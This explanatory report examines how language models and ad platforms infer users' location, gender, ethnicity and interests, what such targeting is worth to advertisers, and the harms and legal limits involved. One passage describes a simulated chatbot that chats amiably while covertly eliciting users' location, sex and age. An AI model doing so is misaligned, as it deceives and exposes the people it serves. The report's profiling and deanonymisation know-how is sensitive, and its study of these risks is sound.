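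Errors were more common in some groups than in others. From names alone, GPT-5 often confused Hispanic users with white users, and Asian users with those labelled "Other". Yang and colleagues suggest that many people from immigrant families use English names online. Adding tweets and pictures reduced the confusion, but "Other" remained difficult, as expected, because its members have little in common. The test is too small to rank the groups, since it included only 28 Asian users and 25 in "Other", and a single user changes either group's accuracy by about four percentage points.

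A model may often have no answer for less carefully selected users. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models choose posts for a feed, used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, to label people who posted on X from their profile descriptions and sample posts. Gender remained unknown for 13.6% of the sample, and minority status for 48.4%. On Bluesky and Reddit, where the data contained no profile descriptions, the models could determine minority status for only about 30%. These figures don't measure how many of the labels were right.

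### Interests and occupations

Advertisers may care more about what people do than about who they are. Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, gave four models 50 tweets from each of 383 users and asked for the person's main interest and occupation. The interests came from a standard list of categories that the advertising industry uses, 25 of which occurred in the sample:

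| Model | Interest | Occupation, 18 groups | Occupation, 38 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.2% | 78.3% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 67.6% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2% | 71.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 30.5% | 35.8% | 2.6% |

All the users had verified accounts, more than 500 followers and a proper profile description. Many such people post about their work, so accuracy would probably be lower for ordinary users. But all four models are now old, and a current one might well do better on the same tweets. The study did not test location, gender or ethnicity.

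### How much the topics contribute

The models tested on Reddit and X read whole posts, so their results do not show what a model could infer from hashtags alone. The state model on Reddit provides partial evidence, because subreddits are topics that users choose, much like hashtags. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 25% when Hemmatian and colleagues ignored all the words and kept only the subreddits and posting hours, so for this model at least, what people wrote was far more revealing than where they posted it. An accuracy of 25% is probably still better than always guessing California, the largest state, which has about 12% of the American population.

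GPT-4 could often infer a user's traits without being given the topic. In 51 cases, Staab and colleagues could label a user only because they saw the subreddit, such as r/Houston. GPT-4 was not given the subreddit but still got many of these cases right from the text.

Hashtags are also rare. In samples of 5,000 posts from each platform, Pagan and colleagues found a hashtag in 2.8% of posts on X, 7.2% on Bluesky and 1.0% on Reddit. An attacker who searches only for hashtags therefore misses nearly all posts. The attacks of 2017 to 2019 counted keywords and trending phrases as topics too, but a language model can also use posts that match no topic, like the one about the sofa.

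For a fair comparison, researchers would give a model only the hashtags of users whose attributes are known, then give the same model those users' full posts, and count the correct answers each time.

### Who can still collect posts

In 2019 Twitter stopped letting people attach exact coordinates to ordinary tweets, although they could still tag a city or a named place. This removed the main source of ground truth for locating users. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data for developers and researchers, and Staab and colleagues could not rebuild several older Twitter datasets because of the new prices. The Decahose, a stream of a tenth of all tweets, also closed that year. The public Reddit archives that Hemmatian and colleagues relied on are no longer distributed.

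These changes hinder the older attacks most, because an attacker with a language model needs only the target's own posts. At X's current prices, collecting a sample the size of the 2023 Reddit test would cost about $34. Analysing the Reddit posts with GPT-4 cost $20, so collecting posts can now cost more than analysing them.

Profiling a whole population is still expensive. Even at the 2023 price of about four cents a profile, reading a million short profiles would have cost about $38,000. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (Li, 2026) warns that running such models on millions of posts can be costly. X's monthly limit for pay-per-use customers would cover 1,000 posts each from only 3,000 people.

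In October 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok, X's own language model, would process more than 100 million posts a day to rank them for users. Pagan and colleagues report that by November Grok was ranking both of X's main feeds. Ranking posts is a different task from inferring the ethnicity of the people who wrote them, but the ranking means that a language model already processes most of what people publish on X.

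Companies that run chatbots don't need public posts to infer these traits, because their users write to them directly. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made friendly conversation while trying to discover its users' location, sex and age. In 224 conversations with simulated users, it was right about location 60% of the time, sex 68% and age 50%.

An outsider can use a search engine to profile one person. For *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent, a language model that can run searches and take other steps by itself. It starts with a full name and an employer or university and compiles a profile from public web pages. More than 90% of the facts it found were correct, and each profile took less than ten minutes and cost under $3.

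Such an agent can also do the reverse and find the name behind anonymous posts. In the researchers' example, a student posts a screenshot of an email accepting a first paper at a security conference, with the name blacked out. Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The city has only one university, and the conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors and affiliations, so the agent can find the student's name by looking for that university on the list.

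### Rewriting posts as a defence

The simplest way to protect a post is to delete the revealing words. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool from Microsoft that detects names, places, organisations, dates, ages and amounts of money, and replaced everything it found with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy for location fell from 86% to 55%. For the five attributes that the tool should have protected, the effect depended on how hard the original inference was:

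| Difficulty for a human reader | Original text | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking worked best on answers that the user had more or less stated. It worked less well on slang and indirect clues, which the tool was not designed to recognise. Level 4 was an exception because a human reader often had to look up a name, such as that of a local event, and the tool had removed it. The hardest level had only 13 labels, so the difference there is a single answer.

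A language model can instead rewrite the whole sentence, changing "Ferry was late again" to "My commute was delayed again". Masking would have left "ferry" in place because it is not a name. Staab and colleagues considered this a promising use of the abilities that make the attack possible. A user could ask a model to guess her location from a draft, rewrite whatever gave it away, and repeat this until the guess was wrong. Tagvisor did much the same with hashtags. Both methods are vulnerable to an attacker who uses a different model.

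People are not good at finding the clues themselves. Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a language model could infer from short texts, then to rewrite the texts to prevent it (*Beyond PII*). Their judgements were little better than chance, and only a limited share of their rewrites worked. A user who edits her posts by hand would probably remove the name of her city but leave other clues to her location, such as a mention of the ferry.

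Rewriting a post can remove some of what the user wanted to say. A post about a delayed commute can leave out the ferry, but #GoHawks has no neutral substitute that would still reach other fans. It is less clear whether people would accept a model's wording. Davoudi and colleagues showed 12 people new tweets that models had written in their style. The participants said they would probably or definitely have written 44 of the 60 tweets from the two most convincing models, Gemini and Llama. However, the sample was very small, and the study used new tweets rather than edited versions of real ones.

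Losing some personal style may even be an advantage, because style can connect an anonymous account to a named one. In another part of the same study, GPT-4 received 20 earlier tweets by a user and had to distinguish that person's later tweets from other people's. Its average score was 94 out of 100 when the other tweets were random and 80 when they were on similar topics. It did equally well on tweets posted after its training, so memorisation does not explain the scores. If everyone's posts went through the same rewriting model, such matching would presumably become harder.

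Like decoy posts, rewriting does little about posts that are already public. Chen and colleagues (2026) describe cases in which search tools based on language models still displayed users' profiles, including phone numbers, after the users had deleted the original posts.

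## What advertisers gain from inferred attributes

Advertisers rarely need to run a classifier themselves. The large platforms have already estimated the gender, age and location of users who never stated them, and advertisers can select an audience by these attributes or let software choose one. Whether this targeting is worth its price depends mainly on how often the estimates are right and how common the target group is.

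### From an inference to an advertisement

Advertisers benefit most directly when they can choose an audience from a menu of attributes. According to X's *Geo, gender, language, and age targeting*, X uses the gender that some users enter in their profiles to infer the gender of others with similar accounts. It infers age in the same way, using the accounts people follow and their interests. X predicts a user's location with models that use IP addresses, GPS signals and other data. Advertisers can then target a country, city or postal code or, in the United States and Japan, a circle with a radius as small as one mile.

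X does not offer ethnicity as a targeting option, and its *Targeting of Sensitive Categories* policy forbids advertisers to target racial or ethnic origin, even indirectly through keywords. But advertisers can target by language, which X infers partly from users' activity. An advertiser who chose the United States as the location and Korean as the language would probably reach many Korean Americans, though not those who post only in English.

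Other platforms have similar menus. An example in Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation for 2026 targets men aged 20 to 24 in Japan, Texas or the area around Menlo Park, California, who like football, travel often, married within the past year and rent their home. TikTok's four basic filters are age, gender, location and language, according to the advertising company Coinis. On its network of partner websites, Google uses browsing instead of posts. According to Google's *Reach people of specific age and gender*, the company may assign a gender or age range to a browser based on the sites visited, and the label applies to the browser, whoever is using it.

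Advertisers can also target topics directly. X's *Keyword targeting* lets an advertiser enter up to 750 words and reach people who have recently searched for them, posted them or interacted with posts containing them. Each keyword automatically covers the matching hashtag, so "coffee" includes #coffee. For broader subjects, X's *Conversation targeting* offers more than 10,000 ready-made topics and uses activity from the past 28 days. Lingering on a post about a topic can put someone in its audience, even if they never write anything.

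The topic distribution still determines who sees the advertisement, even though no classifier has to estimate an attribute here. If 70% of the people in a keyword's audience are women, so are about 70% of the people the advertiser can reach. X combines topics with "or", so adding topics doesn't make the targeting more precise the way it would with naive Bayes. Suppose one topic has 1,000 people, 70% of them in the target group, and another has 9,000, 30% of them in the group. If nobody belongs to both topics, only 34% of the combined audience is in the target group. X combines gender, age and location with "and", so each filter narrows the audience.

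Advertisers can also use keywords as proxies for attributes that X forbids them to target. *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (Bouchaud, 2025) examined advertisements that companies and institutions ran on X in Europe between September 2023 and May 2025. Some keywords were harmless, such as #LupinNetflix for a Netflix series. But the European Commission's home affairs department had excluded people associated with words such as "Christian", "Marine Le Pen" and "Viktor Orban" from advertisements shown 2.2 million times in four countries. The energy company TotalEnergies excluded people interested in Green politicians, according to AI Forensics, which published the study. Because Bouchaud chose the advertisers by hand, the cases do not show how common the practice is. Such keywords are also imprecise, since someone who posts about Le Pen may support or detest her.

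Advertisers can also use X's advertising interface to target their own audiences, built from customer records, website visitors and app users. An advertiser who had guessed customers' ethnicity from their surnames could upload only the names that suited the campaign, and X might not be able to tell how the advertiser had chosen them. X's *Policies for conversion tracking and custom audiences* tells advertisers not to use criteria that could reveal sensitive information about customers.

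A lookalike audience starts from a list of people, such as a shop's customers, or from an account's followers, and adds people who resemble them. On X, an advertiser can enter @NASA to reach people likely to be interested in space. If most of a shop's customers are women, the people added will probably be mostly women too, even though the advertiser didn't specify a gender.

With automated delivery, the advertiser does not have to describe an audience. It names a goal, such as sales, and the platform's software learns from early responses who is likely to buy. In Meta's Advantage+ campaigns, the software can treat an age range or interest that the advertiser enters as only a suggestion. Coinis advises most TikTok advertisers to keep their audience broad and add demographic filters only if the product is really limited to certain groups, though this is a vendor's rule of thumb. The software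 may still, in effect, sort users by gender or ethnicity, because it uses behaviour that differs between groups.

Advertisers could use all of these routes in 2026. However, platforms have largely stopped offering ready-made ethnic categories, such as the "multicultural affinity" groups that Facebook offered until 2020.

### Conversations with chatbots

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has also used conversations with its AI assistant to choose advertisements in most regions. Meta (2025) gives the example of a user who chats about hiking and may then see advertisements for hiking boots, just as if she had posted a video about hiking. Meta says it does not use conversations about racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for this purpose, but it may still use conversations on subjects that correlate with these. For instance, a chat about recipes for Lunar New Year,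 which correlates with ethnicity, might count as an interest in cooking.

Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, notes that the revised privacy policy covers both what users reveal about themselves and what other people tell the assistant about them, including messages those people share with it.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. In May it announced plans to extend the test to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The advertisements appear below the answers. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system uses the current conversation, the user's general location and language, and, if personalisation is on, past chats and the assistant's memory. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but no chats,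 names or precise locations. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

Advertisers can describe the conversations where their product would be relevant, but OpenAI treats these descriptions as hints that don't guarantee a match. OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click for advertisers who set their own limit. If one click in fifty led to a sale, each sale would cost the advertiser $150 to $250.

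Chatbots may make some inferred attributes less useful to advertisers. Someone who asks a chatbot where to buy a wedding dress in Boston has stated a location and what she wants to buy, so a shop would gain little from an estimate of her gender. Attributes inferred from months of posts are most useful when the platform does not know what a person wants at the moment.

### What a correct guess is worth

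Advertisers often pay by the thousand views. If only views by the target group count, the cost of reaching it is:

cost per thousand in-group views = price per thousand views ÷ share of views that reach the group

Suppose that 10% of users belong to the group an advertiser wants to reach, and that a thousand untargeted views cost $5. Only 100 of those views reach the group, so a thousand views within the group cost $5 ÷ 0.10 = $50. If targeting raises the price to $8 per thousand views and 60% of those views reach the group, the cost falls to $8 ÷ 0.60 = $13.33. The advertiser would break even at a targeted price of $30, because $30 ÷ 0.60 is also $50.

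In general, the break-even price is the untargeted price multiplied by the accuracy and divided by the base rate. The same accuracy can therefore be a bargain for a small group and a waste of money for a large one:

| Target group | Share of users | Accuracy of targeting | Untargeted cost per thousand in-group views | Targeted cost at $8 | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group of one in ten | 10% | 60% | $50.00 | $13.33 | $30.00 |
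| Texans, through the tag in the earlier example | 10% | 53% | $50.00 | $15.09 | $26.50 |
| Women | 50% | 60% | $10.00 | $13.33 | $6.00 |
| Men, through #gowarriors | 66% | 71.5% | $7.58 | $11.19 | $5.42 |

An advertiser looking for men should pay at most 42 cents more for an audience of #gowarriors posters than for a random one, even though Zakhary and colleagues classed the hashtag as strongly connected to men. An advertiser looking for a group that makes up 4% of users would be justified in paying $37.50, even if the labels were wrong 70% of the time.

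The calculation overstates the benefit if people outside the group also buy. Suppose a view is worth five cents inside the group and one cent outside it. A thousand untargeted views are then worth $14 and cost $5, a return of $2.80 per dollar spent. A thousand targeted views are worth $34 and cost $8, a return of $4.25 per dollar. Targeting still returns more per dollar, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 3.75.

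Accuracy also doesn't measure how many members of the group the advertiser can reach. Hemmatian and colleagues' model assigned a state to only 1.7 million of 30 million Reddit accounts. A campaign limited to those accounts would miss most of the people in any state.

### Does hiding among three states triple the cost?

Zakhary and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue for Aegis, their program for adding decoy posts. They reason that if the decoys make it unclear whether a user lives in Texas, Alabama or Arizona, an advertiser who wants to reach Texans must advertise to users who might be in any of the three states, and so pay three times as much.

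This is correct if all users in the three states hide in this way, the states have equal numbers of users, and the advertiser has no other information. At $8 per thousand views, a thousand views by Texans would cost $8 with perfect targeting and $24 if only a third of the audience were Texan.

But the states differ in population, with about 31 million people in Texas, 8 million in Arizona and 5 million in Alabama. If users are spread in the same proportions, Texans make up 70% of the combined audience, so reaching them would cost only 1.4 times as much. Reaching Alabamans would cost almost nine times as much. The cost also has a ceiling, because the advertiser can always stop targeting. About 9% of Americans live in Texas, so untargeted views at $5 per thousand would cost about $56 per thousand Texans. That is the same as if Texans hid among seven equal states, so hiding among more than seven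 would not raise the advertiser's cost any further.

The number of people who use the program matters even more. Suppose 1% of users in each state hide and the classifier assigns each of them to one of the three states at random. The audience labelled "Texas" would still be more than 99.8% Texan. The advertiser would lose some of the Texans who hide and pay almost the same price to reach the others. Decoy posts may still protect the person who writes them, but they would make microtargeting noticeably more expensive only if a large share of users wrote them.

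The claim also applies only to advertisers who infer location from posts. An advertiser who selects Texas from X's menu can reach the user whatever she posts about, unless she has also hidden her IP address and switched off location tags.

### How accurate the sold segments are

Much of the evidence on accuracy concerns data brokers, which compile profiles of people they have no direct relationship with and sell the profiles in ready-made groups, called segments. The profiles usually come from web browsing, not social-media posts. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, by Neumann and Tucker, cites a survey that found that 76% of firms that buy such data buy age and 61% buy gender.

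Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery*, tested segments from 19 brokers. They compared them with the answers of people in a survey panel, using the cookies (small files that identify a browser) to connect the two:

| Segment | Brokers | Average accuracy | Share of population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 14 | 42.3% | 50% | 0.85 |
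| Men aged 25–54 | 11 | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.92 |
| Aged 18–24 | 6 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Aged 25–34 | 9 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.43 |
| Aged 35–44 | 10 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.77 |
| Interested in sport | 14 | 87.4% | 67% | 1.30 |
| Interested in travel | 16 | 72.8% | 56% | 1.30 |
| Interested in fitness | 8 | 82.1% | 48% | 1.71 |

The ratio shows how much more an advertiser could pay for targeted views before random views became cheaper. For men it is below 1, so the average segment would have been a bad buy even if it had been free. Two thirds of people are interested in sport anyway, so the 87.4% for sport is less impressive than it looks.

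The gender result may make the brokers look slightly worse than they are. The researchers compared it with a population that is half male, but a broker's segment can contain only panel members the broker has seen. If 60% of the panel were women, 42.3% would be a little better than chance. Shared devices explain some of the errors. Average accuracy was 51.4% in households without children and 37.2% in households with them. Accuracy also varied widely between brokers, from 25.7% to 62.7%, and a buyer cannot easily tell which ones are accurate.

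In a separate test, Neumann and colleagues asked six buying platforms to show a charity's advertisement to Australian men aged 25 to 54. These platforms choose both the data and the websites, and an average of 59% of their views reached the right people, more than twice the population share. The service was expensive, however. Using the researchers' estimates of typical prices, the cost of reaching a thousand men in the target group was:

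| Type of advertisement | Untargeted price | Targeted price | Untargeted cost per thousand in-group views | Targeted cost per thousand in-group views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | $1.67 | $4.20 | $6.30 | $7.12 |
| Video | $11.98 | $18.90 | $45.21 | $32.03 |

Targeting paid off on five of the six platforms for video ads, but on only two for banners. The data fee was $1.33 for both, so it added proportionally less to the price of a video ad. A platform therefore needed an accuracy of only about 42% to break even on video, compared with about 67% on banners.

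Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, found that segments built on statistical inference contained a smaller share of people who help decide on their company's IT purchases than a random sample did. Targeting should be useful for reaching such a rare group, since few ads shown at random would reach it. They surveyed 1,249 Americans whom five brokers had labelled as IT decision-makers and 600 random visitors to the same group of websites and apps. In the random group, 16% had some responsibility for IT purchases. The shares in the two segments built from lists of named people were 18.2% and 16.1%, not significantly better than random. The shares in the three inferred segments were between 9.4% and 11%, significantly worse than random. At least half of the people in every segment said they were not currently employed, though some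 may have said so to avoid questions about their job.

The same study found that data the websites could collect from their own visitors, such as demographics and reading topics, worked better than the brokers' segments. This supports targeting by topic, as long as the company that observes the reading also shows the advertisement. The brokers' errors came partly from matching profiles to browsers.

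Neumann told the news site The Record that many brokers' profiles were no better in 2024 than eight years earlier. In The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*, the former advertising executive Arielle Garcia describes finding herself listed as a Southeast Asian single mother of two. She is married and has no children or Asian ancestry. Another executive, who lives in Connecticut, found himself listed in New Jersey. Garcia blames the errors on brokers' incentives, because putting a person in more segments lets brokers sell that person's data more often. She had seen the same person labelled as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic one.

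The errors are unevenly distributed. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to the effects of social status. Sapiezynski (2024), a co-author, reports that brokers were more likely to have profiles of better-off people, and that those profiles were more likely to be accurate. Race, ethnicity and gender often mattered too, though this varied by country.

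Platforms probably do better, because their users log in and reveal more. In the survey by Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, X correctly guessed the gender of about 90% of the men and women who had not stated it. In an older survey of 963 American Facebook users, conducted in 2018, Pew Research Center (2019) found that 57% of those with a "multicultural affinity" label considered themselves members of the corresponding ethnic group. For a group that made up 13% of users, 57% accuracy would have justified paying more than four times the untargeted price.

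### Effects on sales

An advertiser gains nothing from reaching the right people if they ignore the advertisement or would have bought the product anyway. To measure an advertisement's effect on sales, researchers have to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not.

In *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, Goldfarb and Tucker (2011) used survey answers on 9,596 banner campaigns from 3.3 million people, who had been randomly assigned to see the advertisement or not. After European countries restricted the tracking of web users, the effect of banners on people's stated intention to buy fell by about 65% compared with countries without those rules. The loss was greatest on general websites such as news sites, where it is hard to tell from the page what a reader might want. However, the surveys measured intentions rather than purchases, and countries with and without the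 rules may have differed in other ways.

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent evidence from a randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. It estimates that if Meta could no longer use data from other websites and apps to choose who sees an advertisement, the median cost of gaining one additional customer would rise 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19. Most advertising would still work to some extent without this data.

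Both studies are about tracking what people browse and buy. Neither measures the value of an inferred gender or ethnicity, which is likely to be lower than the value of browsing and purchase data. Someone who put boots in an online basket yesterday is a better prospect for a shoe shop than someone who is merely in the right age group.

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested advertisements matched to people's inferred personalities. They used Facebook Likes to find people who were probably extraverted or introverted, then showed them advertisements written for one type or the other. In a campaign for a beauty retailer, women were about 50% more likely to buy after seeing the version that matched their presumed personality. Other researchers objected that Facebook's own software had helped decide who saw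 which version. The women who saw the matching version may therefore have been more likely to buy anyway, and the study can't separate this from the effect of the matching.

### Cambridge Analytica and political messages

The British company Cambridge Analytica made similar methods famous. It worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign in 2016 and told clients that it could predict voters' personalities and tailor messages to them. Its data came from an app by the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan, who paid Americans to take a personality test and collected their Facebook Likes along with those of their friends. About 270,000 people installed it, but Facebook later estimated that the app had exposed the data of up to 87 million. Kogan used the test-takers to learn which Likes went with which traits, then estimated the traits of people who had never taken the test.

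Investigators found serious privacy violations but little evidence that the company was unusually good at persuading people. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission concluded that the company had deceived the app's users by promising not to collect their names or other identifying information. Britain's Information Commissioner, who examined the company's seized computers, reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly well known and relied on widely available software. Some of its staff had worried that its public claims didn't match its actual work. The predictions cannot have been very precise. When Kosinski and colleagues estimated extraversion from Likes in 2013, their estimates had a correlation of 0.40 with test scores, which accounts for only 16% of the variation between people.

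None of this shows whether the messages changed any votes, and nobody ran an experiment on them at the time. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether targeting makes political messages more persuasive. They measured how different kinds of people responded to a set of messages, then used the results to choose the most promising message for each new participant. When all the messages concerned the same policy, targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives, such as showing everyone the single best message. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they tested. Matching messages to several attributes was no better than matching them to one.

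The participants had stated their attribute. An attacker who had to infer it would gain less, because misclassified people would get a mismatched message. Suppose the best general message moves opinion by 1 point, a matched message by 1.7 points and a mismatched one by 0.8 points. Cohen and Ruths' classifier correctly identified the political leaning of 68% of ordinary Twitter users. At that accuracy, the average effect of targeting is 0.68 × 1.7 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 1.41 points, so its advantage over the general message falls from 70% to 41%.

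Language models can write a separate message for every voter at little cost. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages for 8,587 people, including some messages tailored to the reader's demographic and political attributes. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive than the rest.

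Personal information seemed to help more in a live debate. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 900 people. When GPT-4 received its opponent's gender, age, ethnicity and other details, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without these details, its lead over humans was small enough to be due to chance. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study of 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point to its effect. Training a model to be persuasive and instructing it to use plenty of facts mattered much more.

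For a campaign, knowing whom to contact may be more valuable than knowing how to word the message. A party gains nothing from persuading people who cannot vote in the district, and it can exclude them by location alone. X also lets certified political advertisers in the United States target people by political affiliation, a practice it forbids in most other cases.

### What posts add to what platforms already know

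Platforms have little need to infer location from the topics of posts, because internet addresses and GPS signals also locate people who never post. Augustine Fou, who researches advertising fraud, told The Record that the data brokers sell is generally inaccurate, but that location data is the dangerous exception. Hashtags could help correct a user's location when a virtual private network disguises their internet address, but most users don't hide their address. Inferring gender is also partly unnecessary, because many users state it in their profile. Each gender is also common enough among users that targeting ads by inferred gender leaves little room for profit.

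Inference from posts should be most valuable to advertisers for ethnicity, because few users state it and many ethnic groups are small enough that even a poor classifier beats random selection by a wide margin. But ethnicity is also the attribute that platforms are least willing to sell, so advertisers who want to target it have to use keywords, languages or uploaded lists.

An outsider lacks the platform's data, so posts may be the best evidence available. But collecting them costs far more than showing an advertisement. At X's current prices, 20 posts by one user cost ten cents, and processing them with a language model would add about four cents at 2023 prices. Profiling 1,000 users would cost $140. If 100 of them belonged to the target group and the model identified them all, the cost would be $1.40 per member of that group.

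The outsider could upload the resulting list as an audience, if X's rules allowed it. With 60% accuracy and views at $5 per thousand, each view by someone in the target group would cost 0.8 cents, compared with 5 cents without targeting. At a saving of about 4 cents per view, the person would have to see the advertisement 34 times to cover the cost of the profile. That might be worthwhile for an expensive product or a close election, but probably not for a pair of shoes. The platform avoids this cost because it already has the posts.

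## Harm to users, and the limits set by law, 2016 to 2026

A wrong guess costs an advertiser a fraction of a cent. For the user, even a correct guess can do harm, depending on who acts on it. A guess can expose something the user wanted to keep private, exclude them from an offer such as a job or a flat, help the authorities watch them, or lead to treatment meant for somebody else. Investigators have documented exclusion and surveillance in some detail. The best-documented cases of exposure and of wrong guesses did not involve topic distributions, so the danger of those two harms from hashtags is still mostly hypothetical.

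### Exposure of something withheld

In their outline of LocBorg, Zakhary and colleagues warn that an oppressive government could use an activist's inferred location to arrest or harass her. They do not name anyone this has happened to.

A well-documented case of exposure used phone records. In July 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, obtained commercially sold app data that contained no names. It matched one phone to the places where a senior official of the US bishops' conference lived and worked, and reported that Grindr, a gay dating app, had been used on the phone. The official resigned because of an inference made by an outsider with no official powers. Posts would have been weaker evidence, because a classifier that uses Likes or hashtags produces only a probability, while the phone records showed one device's movements between his home and his office.

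Friends and colleagues usually know a person's gender, ethnicity and city already, so exposing them matters most to people who post under a pseudonym. Someone hiding from a violent former partner has good reason to fear a correct guess at which state they live in, even if it doesn't reveal their address.

### "Ethnic affinity" advertisements, 2016 to 2019

In October 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica bought an advertisement in Facebook's housing categories, aimed at house hunters but excluding everyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. ProPublica's *Facebook lets advertisers exclude users by race* explains that Facebook assigned the affinity from the pages and posts members had liked or engaged with, and did not ask them about race. Facebook therefore inferred the label from topics, much as the Likes study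 by Kosinski and colleagues did.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing advertisements that indicate a preference or limitation based on race, among other things. Facebook replied that an affinity is not the same as race, that its policies prohibited discrimination, and that excluding a group can be harmless, as when an advertiser excludes the Hispanic group from a campaign in English to compare the results with a campaign in Spanish.

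ProPublica's test advertisement offered no housing, so it proves that advertisers could exclude users but not that anyone missed a home. Pew's survey showed that the labels were also imprecise. A landlord who used a label to exclude a group would also have excluded many people outside it, while still advertising to members whom Facebook had failed to label.

In November 2016 Facebook disabled the categories for housing, job and credit advertisements (Fortune, 2016). A year later ProPublica ran another test, using rental housing advertisements, and Facebook approved ones that excluded African Americans and several other groups. According to *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), Facebook then agreed in a lawsuit settlement to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender and certain kinds of location.

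### Skewed delivery when the advertiser chooses no group

Those changes restricted what advertisers could choose. Ali and colleagues studied how Facebook then decides which members of the chosen audience see an advertisement. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements and compared the audiences that Facebook selected.

Facebook reported viewers' gender and location but not their race. The researchers therefore uploaded lists from North Carolina's voter records, which include race, and chose the Black and white voters on each list from different parts of the state, so that a viewer's location indicated their race. They also ran each housing advertisement on a second list with the areas swapped, so that regional tastes would not be mistaken for racial ones.

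Researchers ran Facebook advertisements for eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. The five advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white. The five for janitors reached one over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, an advertisement for supermarket cashiers reached an 85% female audience, and one for taxi drivers a 75% Black audience. Housing advertisements showed little difference by gender, but the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to over 72%. A generic advertisement that linked only to Google's home page was near the top of that range, so some housing advertisements reached an audience with a noticeably smaller Black share than the generic one did.

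Facebook's software must have classified the pictures itself and predicted who would respond. Ali and colleagues tested whether it had instead learned from differences in what men and women clicked on. They made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When the target was everyone in the United States, the invisible male pictures still reached an audience that was about 60% male, compared with about 45% for the invisible female ones. Users' clicks could not have caused this gap, because the squares looked identical to them.

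The advertiser's budget also affected who saw an advertisement. The same advertisement reached an audience that was over 55% male on the smallest budgets and under 45% male on the largest, probably because more advertisers compete for women and a low bidder loses most of those auctions. An employer with a small budget could therefore reach mostly men without intending to.

These experiments counted views, not job offers, so they cannot show how many people missed out on a job. The differences in who saw each advertisement could also reflect differences in who was qualified. To account for this, in 2021 Imana, Korolova and Heidemann compared advertisements for two jobs with similar requirements, delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. Domino's drivers were mostly men and Instacart's mostly women. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to a more male audience than the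 Instacart one, but LinkedIn did not. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) extended the method to colleges and found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, showed advertisements for some for-profit colleges to a larger share of Black users than advertisements for comparable public colleges.

### The settlement of 2022

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta and settled the same day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the complaint covered Meta's targeting options, lookalike tool and delivery software. Meta agreed to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads, not to offer housing advertisers any options related to protected characteristics, and to build a system to correct skewed delivery. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing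 Act allowed.

The result is the Variance Reduction System. It compares a group's share of an advertisement's views with that group's share of all recent advertising views within the target audience:

variance = ½ × sum, over the groups, of |share of the audience's recent views − share of this advertisement's views|

If men and women each account for half of the audience's recent views, but 70% of an advertisement's views go to men, the variance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, or 20%. To eliminate it, a fifth of the views would have to move from men to women. The system shifts views by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid for particular users. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* sets targets for housing advertisements by the end of 2023. The variance by sex had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of these advertisements, and the variance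 by race had to be 10% or less for 81% of them.

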